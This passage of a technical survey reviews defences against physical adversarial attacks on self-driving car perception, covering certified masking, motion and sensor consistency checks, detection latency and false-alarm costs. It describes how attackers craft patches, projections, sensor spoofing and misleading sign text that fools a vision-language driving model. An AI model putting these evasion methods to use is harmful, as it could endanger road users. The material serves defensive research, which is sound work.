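The proofs for the classifiers' defences hold only if the patch is no larger than assumed. A sticker takes up the same share of a cropped sign at every distance, so a manufacturer can set the size limit in centimetres. When the assumed area was four times the real one, PatchCleanser's accuracy on clean images hardly changed, although its certified rate fell. In PatchCensor, a higher limit causes more alarms.

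Published tests mostly use patches covering about 2% of the image, but real attacks can be larger. The infrared display that Kühr and colleagues held in front of signs was 30 cm wide. On a sign 60 cm across, it would take up a quarter of the image. PatchCensor certified only 28% of GTSRB signs against patches of that size.

Two small stickers can also defeat masks designed for one. The defender can mask every pair of positions instead, but this requires many more copies and hides more of the sign in each. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser's certified rate was 45.8% for two patches that each covered 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% for a single patch covering 2%. A long strip may also stick out from under a square mask of much greater area. A set of six mask shapes can cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, but the certified rate with this set was 49.8%, compared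 with 68.2% for square patches alone. In similar tests, HiCert lost less than two percentage points of certified accuracy but produced more false alarms.

Masking does not help against a poster that covers the whole sign, because a mask that hides the poster also hides the sign, and any smaller mask leaves part of the attack visible. The same applies to semi-transparent patterns and projected light that cover the whole sign. In all these cases the masked copies may well agree on the wrong label, so their agreement is not evidence that the label is right.

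### Certified detection only under attack

A car's computer also has other work to finish on time, and running a detector dozens of times per frame would delay it. *ARES* (2025) applies an idea from mixed-criticality systems, which run tasks of different importance and give the critical ones more time when they need it. The car normally uses a fast detector without a guarantee. When the system detects an attack, it switches to a slow, certifiably robust detector. A scheduler assigns priorities to the car's tasks and checks in advance whether they will all meet their deadlines, including during the switch.

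In experiments, this arrangement processed up to 8.9 times as many frames per second as the baseline. It also increased by 40.8% to 62.9% the proportion of randomly generated task sets that the scheduler could guarantee to finish on time.

This saving weakens the guarantee, because the certified detector protects only the frames it processes, and it runs only after something else detects an attack. If a patch hides a sign without triggering the switch, the car stays in the fast mode and the guarantee does not apply. ARES as a whole can therefore be no more reliable against hiding attacks than the detector that triggers the switch.

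## Checking a detection against motion, scene and other sensors

The detector that triggers such a switch can use evidence other than the pixels of the sign. A car also records how an object moves from frame to frame, what surrounds it and how fast the car itself is travelling. Many designs add a laser scanner, radar or a stored map. A consistency check compares the camera's label with this other evidence and raises an alarm if the two conflict. It works in the same way for stickers, screens and projections, and an attacker who knows of it has to fake the other evidence too. But it can catch an attack only if the false label conflicts with the evidence it uses.

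### Movement that does not fit the label

PercepGuard, which Man, Muller and colleagues introduced in *That Person Moves Like A Car* in 2023, checks whether an object moves as its label implies. The tracker describes each object as a sequence of boxes, and each box by its centre coordinates, height and width. A pedestrian on the pavement usually has a tall, narrow box that drifts towards the edge of the picture as the car approaches, while a car in front has a wide box that stays near the middle.

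PercepGuard feeds the boxes one by one into a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of everything so far:

gᵢ = R(bᵢ, gᵢ₋₁).

Here bᵢ is the latest box, gᵢ₋₁ the previous summary and R the recurrent network, which never receives the image. A final layer turns the summary into a class, such as "car". If this class differs from the object detector's label, the system raises an alarm.

Man and colleagues trained the check on BDD100K, a set of American driving videos, to distinguish bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. It raised a false alarm for 5% of unattacked objects. Four or five boxes were enough for a decision, which the researchers convert to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. However, the videos had only five frames a second, so five boxes covered nearly a second of movement. An object moves much less in 0.17 seconds, so the check may need more frames at the higher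 frame rate.

The test attack made the object detector label a car as a person, which could cause the vehicle behind to brake hard on a motorway. PercepGuard detected at least 99.6% of attacks not designed to evade it. An attacker who knows about PercepGuard also optimises the patch to change the shape and position of the bounding boxes. With a patch of 20 by 20 pixels in an image of 416 by 416, PercepGuard detected 98.7% of these attacks. With 60 by 60 pixels, enough to cover the back of most cars in the videos, it detected 85.7%. When the attacker could alter everything in view except the sky, it detected 42%.

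The informed attacks exploit the fact that boxes show movement only relative to the camera. When one car follows another at 30 mph, the box ahead hardly moves, and neither does the box of a pedestrian in front of a waiting car. The attacker then only has to make the box tall and narrow. Man and colleagues therefore gave the network two more inputs, the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object. They tested this version on simulated drives with the largest patch:

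| What the informed attacker controls | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Camera image | 99.4% |
| Camera image and lidar | 97.9% |
| Camera image and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| All three | 72.7% |

The car's own speed contributes most, because the network can infer relative speed from the changing size of the box. The speed reading is also hard to fake, since known attacks on speed sensors need equipment within a few centimetres of the car. The improvement from 85.7% on real videos to 99.4% on simulated ones does not come from the extra inputs alone, because the type of video also changed. The false alarm rate in the simulation was 8%.

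The team also mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a truck, or shone a projector at the truck, and followed in a second vehicle. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses happened at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. Some of the 45 attacks were informed, but the monitor was only large enough for the smallest patch, which had rarely evaded PercepGuard in the digital tests.

For traffic signs, the method has a narrower use. It can reject a "stop sign" moving along on the back of a truck, as it did in these tests. It has little evidence for detecting that a real stop sign has been misread as a speed limit sign, because both kinds of sign stand still at the roadside. It also cannot detect a hiding attack, which leaves no bounding box to check.

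### Attacks with plausible movement

Other groups have since tested PercepGuard with less favourable results. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, found that it detected 95.9% of attacks on vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians but had a false alarm rate of 23%. Part of the problem was that printed or projected attacks often fail in some frames, which makes the tracked object seem to jump from place to place. PercepGuard also mistook some slow cyclists for vehicles.

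*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a rival defence, reports an F1 score of 0.781 for PercepGuard on 147 attacked sequences. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. The figures from PercepGuard's developers would give about 0.97 on equal numbers of attacked and clean sequences.

An attacker can also leave the label and the movement in agreement. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes attacks on camera systems that follow a moving target, including a version designed to keep the boxes consistent over time. PercepGuard flagged 2.8% of these attacks, less than its usual false alarm rate. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts the boxes slightly to mislead the car about where another vehicle is heading. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes, because the vehicle still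 had the right label and moved like a vehicle.

Several of PercepGuard's developers later built VOGUES, which addresses attacks on the tracker. In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) report that an informed attacker needs changes 30 times as strong as those in earlier tracker attacks. In *FlyTrap*'s tests, VOGUES also raised more alarms under attack than in normal tracking. The attack had to fool a separate object detector as well, but did not do so in every frame.

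### The car's own movement as evidence

In *VisionGuard*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) base a defence on the unreliability of physical attacks. They watched the published videos of nine attacks and found none that worked throughout. If a stop sign keeps vanishing from the detector's output and coming back, the car brakes, releases the brake and brakes again. VisionGuard detects this irregular driving using data from satellite positioning and the car's inertial sensors. It doesn't need a box around the attacked object, so it can also respond to hiding attacks.

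A Kalman filter first combines the sensor readings into an estimate s of the car's position, heading and speed. A statistical model then makes two predictions from earlier estimates. The prediction s₁ covers the near future and uses a longer stretch of history, while s₂ looks several steps ahead and uses only the most recent values. If s differs from both predictions by more than set thresholds, VisionGuard enters a warning state. For a fixed period, 50 time steps in the main tests, it adds up the differences:

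AR = Σ (‖s − s₁‖ + ‖s − s₂‖).

If AR exceeds another threshold, the system reports an attack and brings the car gently to a stop. Otherwise it cancels the warning. The waiting period lets the system tell attacks from ordinary braking, which also departs from the prediction but then settles into a steady pattern.

VisionGuard detected every attack in simulated drives with different weather, speeds and roads. Han and colleagues also compared it with PercepGuard and DetectorGuard, the certified defence against hiding attacks, on attacked stop signs:

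| Defence | Sign hidden | Sign misread as a speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | 71% | 0% |
| PercepGuard | 0% | 100% |
| VisionGuard | 100% | 100% |

PercepGuard's 100% detection rate is surprising, because the two signs move alike. A run counted as a detection if PercepGuard raised an alarm at any point, and Han and colleagues don't report its false alarm rate in this test. Some of the alarms may therefore have been unrelated to the attack.

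In a test with a small robot vehicle driven towards printed stop signs at 18 km/h, VisionGuard detected the attack in all 30 runs. With harmless signs, its false alarm rate was 0% when the sign was on the left and 3.3% when it was on the right. In other tests, heavy rain, dense fog and a very bumpy road also caused false alarms because they made the object detector itself unreliable.

A check on the car's movement comes late because the car must first react to the wrong detections. In the simulated comparison, the alarm came 5.0 to 6.5 seconds into ten-second runs. AdROD triggers when a tracked sign abruptly disappears, so it can act before the car changes speed.

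The defence also depends on attacks continuing to fail on some frames. Han and colleagues derive an upper bound on the chance of fooling the detector in every frame, and this bound falls exponentially with the number of frames. In a simple version of the argument, an attack that works on 95% of frames has a 0.95⁷⁰, or about 3%, chance of working on 70 consecutive frames. But this treats the frames as independent, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Wu and colleagues' printed patch, for example, hid a stop sign continuously for part of the approach.

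An attacker does not need to fool the detector in every frame. If the detector finds a sign only in isolated frames, the tracker never adds it to its list, and the car drives past at a steady speed. A car with spatial memorization could also brake for an invented sign as smoothly as for a real one. In either case, VisionGuard would have nothing unusual to detect. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently steady attack would never trigger the warning state, but they know of no way to build one.

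### Light, surroundings, size and behaviour

Movement is also poor evidence when an image appears for only a moment. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues studied "phantoms", projected or displayed images that a driver-assistance system mistakes for real objects. Their detector, GhostBusters, uses four small networks to assess a detected object's light, context, surface and depth, and a fifth to combine the results.

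A stop sign projected onto a tree might be too bright for its surroundings, appear where no sign would stand, have bark showing through it and follow the shape of the trunk. An attacker would have to correct all these faults at once, which is hard with a projector. But these faults are specific to projections and screens. A printed sign on a real post has natural lighting, a solid surface and the right depth, so it would probably pass these checks. Later work on phantom detection includes Phade, which Zhang and colleagues list in their survey.

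PhySense, from 2024, applies a similar idea to road users. It estimates a three-dimensional box around each object, then collects three kinds of evidence. The first is the object's fixed properties, namely its size and surface texture. The second is its behaviour, such as turning or changing lanes, which a recurrent network trained on 13,857 labelled examples identifies. The third is its interactions with other objects, which PhySense describes with rules, for instance that a following vehicle tends to match the speed of the one in front. These interactions can help expose a wrong label, because the driver behind a car still reacts to it as a car even if the camera system labels it a pedestrian.

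PhySense uses measurements of an object, such as its size, as evidence of its class. Suppose 40% of cars and 0.5% of pedestrians in the training data have a measured width between 1.5 and 2 metres, and the data contain four times as many cars as pedestrians. By Bayes' rule, an object of that width is 4 · 0.4 / 0.005 = 320 times as likely to be a car as a pedestrian.

PhySense then looks for the combination of labels that best explains the whole scene. It maximises

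E = Σₖ [A(yₖ) + w₁(yₖ) · B(yₖ) + Σⱼ w₂(yₖ, yⱼ) · I(k, j)],

where yₖ is the label of object k. A is the support for this label from size and texture, and B is the support from behaviour. I(k, j) is 1 if objects k and j interact and 0 otherwise, and the weights w₁ and w₂ come from training. If the best label for an object differs from the object detector's label, PhySense raises an alarm and suggests its own label as a replacement.

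On two driving datasets and a set of simulated videos, the system detected more than 99% of mislabelled objects and gave the right label for more than 98%. The false alarm rate was at most about 5%. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the errors to confusion between cars and trucks, which should seldom matter because a self-driving car responds to both in much the same way. When they retrained the system without size information, the share of correct replacement labels fell from 98% to 70%. Removing any one of texture, behaviour or interactions instead reduced it to between 83% and 89%.

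The system relies most on size, which may be a weakness because it estimates the three-dimensional boxes from the same camera image that the attacker has altered. A patch optimised to distort these boxes might weaken that evidence. Yu and colleagues tested informed attackers and describe the system as harder to attack but "not bulletproof".

The main tests covered bicycles, buses, cars, trucks and pedestrians, but not signs, for which different physical evidence is useful. Man and colleagues cite an earlier design that compares a sign's label with its colour, text and shape. An octagonal sign misclassified as "80 km/h" would fail this check even with a sticker across the lettering. A 30 km/h sign misread as 80 km/h would pass on colour and shape, because the two signs differ only in their digits, which the attacker may have altered.

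### Checking a lane line against the road

A patch on the road can also make a lane detector report a line that isn't there, and a car that follows that line may leave its lane. In a 2021 workshop paper, *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Ju and Wagner leave the lane detector unchanged and add a small network that decides whether each reported line is real.

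Lines bend and narrow with distance, so the system straightens them before the added network checks them. It fits a smooth curve to the reported line, takes a short row of pixels across the curve at each point, rotates the rows until they are level and stacks them. This produces a 128 by 40 pixel strip in which a real line runs straight up the middle. The added network, which has only three layers, then labels the strip "real" or "fake". To train it, the researchers generated fake lines that start on a real one and veer away.

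The threshold was set so that the network wrongly rejected 5% of real lines in a validation set. In the final test, the network detected 96% of fake lines when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 8/255 but did not try to fool the check. When the attacker also tried to fool the check, the network detected 90% of these fake lines and about 98% or more of attacks with patches. The check added 10% to the processing time.

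The detection rate depends heavily on the threshold. When Xu and colleagues lowered the rate of wrongly rejected real lines to 1%, the network missed half of the informed attacks that changed every pixel. The informed attacker worked in two stages because the straightening step has no usable gradient. The first stage created the fake line, and the second altered the straightened strip and copied the changes back into the image. An attack that optimised both stages together might do better. The tests used only digital images, so they do not show how well the check works on a worn or wet road.

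### Several cameras and a simulated drive

End-to-end driving systems turn sensor data directly into steering and braking, and may not produce labelled boxes for a consistency check to use. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested three attacks on two such systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. The test was closed-loop, so each steering error changed what the cameras recorded next. The attacks interfered with the camera instead of the scene. One used sound waves to disturb the image stabiliser and blur the picture, another used electromagnetic interference to add coloured stripes, and the third inserted small digital changes that made object detectors report objects that were not there.

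The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for every offence. For example, a collision with another vehicle multiplies it by 0.6, and running a red light by 0.7. With every frame blurred, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Blurring one frame in eleven, or about two a second, reduced Transfuser's score to 36, the same as completing the route but colliding with two other vehicles.

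The individual scores are unreliable because they all come from one 1.1 km route. Medium-strength stripes left Transfuser's score at 100 when they affected every fourth frame but reduced it to 21.6 when they affected only every eleventh. Interfuser did better under some attacks than without one. The collapse under continuous blurring is too large to be chance, but the smaller differences may depend on which cars happened to be nearby.

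The detector, also called AD², compares images from three cameras with overlapping views and from two successive moments. It condenses each image into 64 numbers. It has two attention modules, which are network components that weigh parts of their input against each other. One compares the cameras, and the other compares the two moments. A final layer classifies the input as normal or as one of the three attacks. The detector made no errors on 4,450 test samples from a route not used in training. It took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics card.

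This is a much easier test than the driving one. Sahu and colleagues ran the detector on recorded frames, so they did not measure whether its alarms would have prevented any of the collisions. They had also trained it on the same three attacks. A method trained only on clean images could separate the blurred images but not the other two kinds, which suggests that the perfect score depends on having examples of the attacks to train on. They did not test attacks designed to evade the detector. It may also be of little use against a sticker on a sign, because a real object looks consistent from all three cameras and from one frame to the next.

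### What lidar, radar and maps can confirm

Sensors that work on a different principle provide more independent evidence than additional cameras. Besides lidar, a car may carry radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves. A stored map holds information collected before the drive. Each can confirm only part of what the camera reports:

| Evidence | What it can confirm | What it cannot confirm |
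|---|---|---|
| Lidar | A solid object of a certain size stands at this distance | The text of a new sign |
| Radar | Something at this distance reflects radio waves and is approaching at this speed | The text of a new sign, or the object's exact shape |
| Stored map | A stop sign or speed limit applied here when the map was last updated | A sign put up, moved or removed since then |

Lidar is a strong check against a pedestrian projected onto the road, because it detects only flat asphalt there. It also helps when a patch hides a real pedestrian or car from the camera. Man and colleagues suggest this kind of cross-check for hiding attacks, which their own system cannot detect. Lidar helps less with a hidden stop sign, because it may still detect a plate on a post, but that isn't enough to establish that the car must stop. A sticker that makes the car misread the sign also leaves the plate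 in place, so lidar confirms only that a sign is there.

A map can help when the camera misses a permanent sign. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction, the car can prepare to stop even if the camera doesn't detect it. The research car in Pavlitska and colleagues' traffic-light experiment instead used a map to discard detections of traffic lights that did not exist. However, a map can't confirm a temporary speed limit at roadworks, and a car that always trusted the map over the camera would ignore that limit. Choosing the lower of two conflicting speed limits avoids this problem, but lets an attacker slow traffic with a false sign.

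The additional sensor must also be reliable. When Yu and colleagues gave PhySense three-dimensional boxes from lidar instead of the camera, its accuracy fell to 85.6%, because the lidar system sometimes missed objects even when it was not under attack.

### Attacks on combined sensors

A car with additional sensors does not necessarily use them to check the camera. In the AD² driving tests, Sahu and colleagues attacked only the cameras, yet both driving systems drove dangerously when every frame was blurred. The systems had learned to merge their inputs into one driving decision, and nothing in that training required them to rely less on a camera that disagreed with the other sensors. Interfuser, one of the two, generally lost less of its score, which the paper attributes to a separate safety controller that limits its actions.

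An attacker can also deceive two sensors with one object. Han and colleagues describe 3D-printed benches, toy cars and traffic cones with shapes optimised to hide them from a system that combines camera and lidar. In their overview of attacks, such objects have a success rate of 84.8%. A cross-check finds no disagreement when both sensors miss the object.

Lidar can also be attacked, as the false cars in the tests of the moving-target lidar defence showed. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes an early countermeasure that checks whether lidar detections are consistent over time. It detected false cars with a 98% success rate and processed 41 frames a second. The paper leaves to later work a stronger attacker who injects points over many successive frames and could therefore imitate a moving car.

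Attackers can also target sensor timing. Sensor fusion depends on the camera image and the lidar scan showing the same moment, and *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) examines attacks that misalign them. If the vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h, a delay of 0.2 seconds in one sensor shifts a stationary object by 2.8 metres relative to the other. A cross-check could then reject a real pedestrian because the two positions do not match.

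These attacks require more skill or equipment than applying a sticker, and some must stay synchronised with a moving car, so an independent sensor makes many attacks harder. It helps less if one object or signal can deceive both sensors, just as an ensemble helps less if its networks share weaknesses.

### Vision-language models as teachers and checkers

A vision-language model processes images together with text and can describe a sign in words. Its knowledge of signs could help to identify one whose surface looks odd but whose shape, colours and symbol are still recognisable. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) use a method called LAMDA to pass some of this knowledge to a small classifier during training. The vision-language model does not run in the car, so LAMDA adds no processing time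 there.

A vision-language model first writes a one-sentence description of each kind of sign, such as "white sign, red border, number 50". A text encoder turns the descriptions and the names of the signs into lists of numbers, arranged so that similar meanings have similar numbers. The classifier then trains on ordinary, unattacked images to minimise

L = L_class + λ · L_description + μ · L_name.

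The first term penalises wrong labels. The second pulls the features of each image towards the description of the right sign and away from the descriptions of other signs. The third trains the classifier to recognise which sign names are close in meaning, so that it treats some wrong answers as worse than others.

The table gives the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet-18, on GTSRB signs:

| Images | Ordinary training | LAMDA |
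|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 96.0% | 99.99% |
| Shadow across the sign | 61.4% | 73.9% |
| Light shining on the sign | 75.8% | 79.4% |
| Printed patch | 50.4% | 54.8% |

MohajerAnsari and colleagues compared ten methods on four classifiers and two datasets, GTSRB and LISA. LAMDA was the only method that improved every classifier under all three attacks on both datasets. Its largest gain was 13.2 percentage points, against light attacks on LISA. But some classifiers improved only slightly. Swin-T, which already classified 99.5% of unattacked GTSRB signs correctly, gained 1.0 to 3.3 points under attack.

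Even with LAMDA, ResNet-18 misclassified almost half of the signs with a printed patch. The researchers built all the attacks on other networks, so the results measure protection against transferred attacks but not against an informed attacker. They left adversarial training out of the comparison because every method had to learn from clean images only.

A vision-language model could instead run in the car and check whether a sign's wording and appearance support the classifier's label. It would add knowledge that the classifier lacks, but also a new weakness, because it would read any text an attacker placed in view. *CHAI* (2026), a study of attacks that use misleading text on signs, reports a success rate of 81.8% against DriveLM, a vision-language system for driving. Such a sign needs no noise-like pattern, so a detector that searches for patch-like texture would be unlikely to flag it.

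The damage an attacker can do depends on how much control the second model has over the final label. If it can override the classifier, as the text reader in Khan and colleagues' sign classifier can, the attacker only has to mislead the second model. If it can only raise an alarm, misleading text can cause a false alarm, but a wrong label gets through only if both networks agree on it. A single printed word might still make them agree if both rely on the lettering.

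## The cost of an alarm in computing time, false alarms and braking

These checks can prevent an accident only if they finish while the car still has room to brake. Most developers time their defence on their own hardware with their own object detector, so the published figures are hard to compare. Wu and colleagues timed several defences under the same conditions and expressed each result as a multiple of the undefended detector's running time. One of the defences was JPEG compression, which removes fine detail from the image before detection.

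In the table, the distances assume that the undefended detector takes 15 milliseconds per frame, as on the Jetson AGX Xavier, and that the multiples also hold there. The last column is for one patch on stop signs:

| Defence | Running time | Distance travelled per frame at 40 km/h | Benign accuracy (mAP) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.2 m | 0.562 | 85.1% |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 1 | 0.2 m | 0.539 | 18.7% |
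| Gradient smoothing | 1.1 | 0.2 m | 0.472 | 64.4% |
| SAC | 5.6 | 0.9 m | 0.558 | 85.1% |
| JPEG compression | 6.7 | 1.1 m | 0.537 | 80.8% |
| ObjectSeeker | 96.6 | 16 m | 0.557 | 75.9% |

Slower defences did not protect the sign better. ObjectSeeker took almost 100 times as long as the plain detector, yet the attack still succeeded in three quarters of the images, because masking works poorly when the patch lies on the sign itself. AdROD's continuous mode took 13.1 times as long as the plain detector and reduced the attack's success rate to 21.8%. Gradient smoothing took hardly any time but reduced accuracy the most. The detector found 43.6% of the objects in clean photographs with it, compared with 51.5% without it.

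Wu and colleagues cite a 100-millisecond limit for perception, which is about 6.7 times the plain detector's running time on the Jetson. JPEG compression alone would use all of that time. With a slower detector, some defences would increase the running time by a smaller multiple. SAC runs its patch-finding network once per image, which adds about 69 milliseconds regardless of the detector, so it would only about double the running time of a 60-millisecond detector. ObjectSeeker runs the detector itself repeatedly, so its multiple would stay roughly the same.

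Wu and colleagues did not time Jedi, which existed only as a MATLAB program. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured 1.13 seconds per image for Jedi and 0.32 seconds for their own PatchBlock. Using a laptop's power sensors, they also estimated that Jedi used 48.9 joules per batch of images and PatchBlock used 15.8. If a batch holds two to four images, as in their other tests, an equally efficient computer would need a steady 240 to 490 watts to run Jedi on 20 images a second, and 80 to 160 watts to run PatchBlock. Batching also adds delay. At 20 frames a second, the first image in a batch of four waits 0.15 seconds for the last.

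### From delay to distance

A car seldom acts on a single frame. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, it starts to stop only after three detections. If the car needs n frames, processes f frames a second, travels at speed v and brakes with deceleration a, it stops after

d = v · n/f + v²/(2a).

A car at 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second) travels 1.7 metres in the 0.15 seconds that three frames take at 20 frames a second. At 5.4 frames a second, AdROD's rate in the continuous mode, three frames take 0.56 seconds and the car travels 6.2 metres. Moderate braking at 3 m/s² needs another 20.6 metres, so the slower rate raises the total stopping distance from about 22 to 27 metres. With ObjectSeeker on the Jetson, the car would travel 48 metres before it began to brake.

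An extra four or five metres may be tolerable in a city if the camera detects the sign early enough. When Wu and colleagues slowed detection in their simulation, the undefended car's results hardly changed, and its missed stops depended mainly on its speed. On a motorway at 100 km/h, the same 0.56-second delay adds 15 metres.

### Alarms per hour

A camera that records 20 frames a second produces 72,000 frames an hour. An anomaly detector with a false alarm rate of 1% would flag 720 of them. Developers often set the threshold to give a rate of 5% on clean images, which would flag 3,600 frames an hour, or an average of one every second.

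Waiting for three flagged frames in a row would reduce false alarms, but by less than if the frames were independent. Neighbouring frames show almost the same street, so a shadow or mural that triggers the detector in one frame will probably trigger it in the next. If the frames were independent, this rule would leave 0.01³ · 72,000 = 0.07 false alarms an hour, or about one in 14 hours of driving.

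Suppose that 90% of the time, the frame after a falsely flagged one is also falsely flagged. The 720 flagged frames then form about 72 runs averaging ten frames, and 81% of these runs last at least three frames, so the car gets 58 alarms an hour. That is about 800 times as many as with independent frames, although the false alarm rate per frame is still 1%. A test on separate photographs cannot reveal this difference, so developers would have to count alarms per hour on long recordings of ordinary driving.

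### One attacked sign in a million

Most alarms will be false even if the detector is good, because attacks are rare. Nobody knows how rare, so take one sign in a million as an example. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of clean signs would raise, per million signs, 0.95 true alarms on average and about 10,000 false ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

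p = 0.95 · 10⁻⁶ / (0.95 · 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 · 0.999999),

or about 1 in 10,500.

Catching every attack would improve this only to 1 in 10,000. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, making 1 alarm in 106 real. For half of all alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million, the same as the rate of attacks. If the car acted only when two checks with the original error rates both raised an alarm, 1 in 112 of these joint alarms would be real, provided the checks' errors were independent. They might well not be, since a dirty or faded sign could set off both.

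These odds limit how strongly the car should react. Let B be the harm that a response prevents when the alarm is real, and C the harm that it does when the alarm is false. The response does more good than harm only if

p · B > (1 − p) · C.

In the example, B must be about 10,500 times as large as C. Running a stop sign may well be that many times as bad as half a second of gentle slowing, but it is hard to argue that this holds for an emergency stop with a lorry close behind.

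### Vehicles that brake for no reason

Complaints to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, give some idea of the effects of unneeded braking. NHTSA attributes none of the reported events to an attack, but a car that brakes on a false alarm would affect the traffic behind it in the same way.

The largest case concerned "phantom braking" in Tesla cars using cruise control or more advanced driver assistance. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed a four-year investigation, counts 25,900 reports among 695,000 cars. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds although the lane ahead was empty. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Part of the pattern in Tesla's data coincided with its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla changed the software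 in early 2022, and incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025.

Automatic emergency braking, a separate system that acts when a collision seems imminent, has a worse record. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) concerns an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks. Daimler stated that most false activations were very short and reduced the speed by 5 mph, but one report involved a death. NHTSA upgraded an existing investigation of the Honda CR-V and Accord to a fuller analysis in 2024, and NHTSA did the same for the Honda Insight and Passport in 2025:

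| Vehicles | Reports | Reports of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 25,900 | 0 |
| Daimler trucks | 347 | 24 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord (owners' complaints) | 1,294 | 31 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 475 | 3 |

These figures do not give the risk of a crash each time a vehicle brakes without reason, because drivers are more likely to report an event that ended in a crash, and many short activations probably go unreported.

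The danger depends partly on how much speed the front car loses. If the driver behind slows in the same way after a delay τ, the gap between the vehicles shrinks by Δv · τ, where Δv is the speed that the front car loses. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by 13 metres when the front car slows by 20 mph, and by 47 metres when it brakes from 70 mph to a standstill. A driver following one second behind at 70 mph has a gap of 31 metres, which is enough for the slowdown but not for the stop.

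False braking also depends on the design of the braking system. In the Daimler investigation, trucks of the same model and year with a system from another supplier had a significantly lower rate of claims. Adding a sensor does not necessarily help, since the sensor itself may cause false braking. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes a November 2026 recall of more than 6,000 trucks in which the radar software can revert to a default setting. The software then treats the radar as mounted further left on the truck than it is, so the truck may brake for a slow vehicle in the next lane.

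The evidence on rear-end crashes involving driverless cars is reassuring so far. *Rise of the machines*, a 2026 study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often than into the back of a human-driven car.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. This large share is compatible with a low rate of rear-end crashes if the cars have few crashes of other kinds. The Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light in 24 of the 48 crashes, and was moving in only 13. Neither source counts how often the cars braked for no reason, but a study by Missy Cummings, which Land Line cites, found that driverless cars do stop abruptly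 without cause. The crash figures also reflect the cars' present rate of false alarms, and an attack detector would add to that rate.

### Responses short of an emergency stop

The mildest response to an alarm is to reject the suspicious reading and keep the last trusted one. This does no harm if the alarm is false and nothing has changed. An old speed-limit reading can stay valid for kilometres, but a traffic light may change within seconds. If a poster below the light triggers an alarm in every frame, the car could still act on an old green reading after the light has turned red. If a patch on a sign already works when the sign comes into view, the car has no trusted reading to fall back on.

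A vehicle can reasonably fall back on a stored map when it misreads a permanent sign, but the map omits new temporary signs and cannot reveal a hidden pedestrian on a crossing.

Slowing down gently gives the system more time and shortens the braking distance. Going from 40 to 30 km/h at 1 m/s² takes 2.8 seconds. In that time the camera records more than 50 further frames from new distances, and the patch may no longer work at some of them. The car also needs 44% less distance to brake from 30 km/h than from 40 km/h. But slowing repeatedly is dangerous. With 58 false alarms an hour, the car would slow about once a minute, and following drivers would start to overtake or close up.

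In a car with driver assistance, the system can hand over to the driver, who can easily read a stop sign with a sticker on it. The Tesla drivers usually cancelled the unneeded braking with the accelerator, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lane. But those drivers could feel the braking. After a hiding attack, the car keeps going, and the driver has to look up, notice the sign and brake. At 40 km/h, the car travels 11 metres every second until the driver brakes. A driver who has had hundreds of false alarms is also unlikely to respond quickly to the next alarm, even if it is real.

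In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* already requires a car to warn the driver when the braking system detects a malfunction or a blocked sensor. A printed patch causes neither, so a car would need an attack detector to warn the driver about a patch.

### When no driver can take over

A driverless car can ask a remote operator for help. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the answers came late, and some cars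 stood at junctions with their hazard lights on. Waymo halted the service and resumed it a day later.

The same bottleneck would limit a response to attack alarms. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars at the time. If each sent one request for help an hour and every request took an operator 30 seconds, 21 operators would be busy all the time. At 58 alarms per car per hour, Waymo would need about 1,200 operators. Both figures assume that requests arrive evenly, but a power cut, a storm or a sticker at a busy junction produces many at once.

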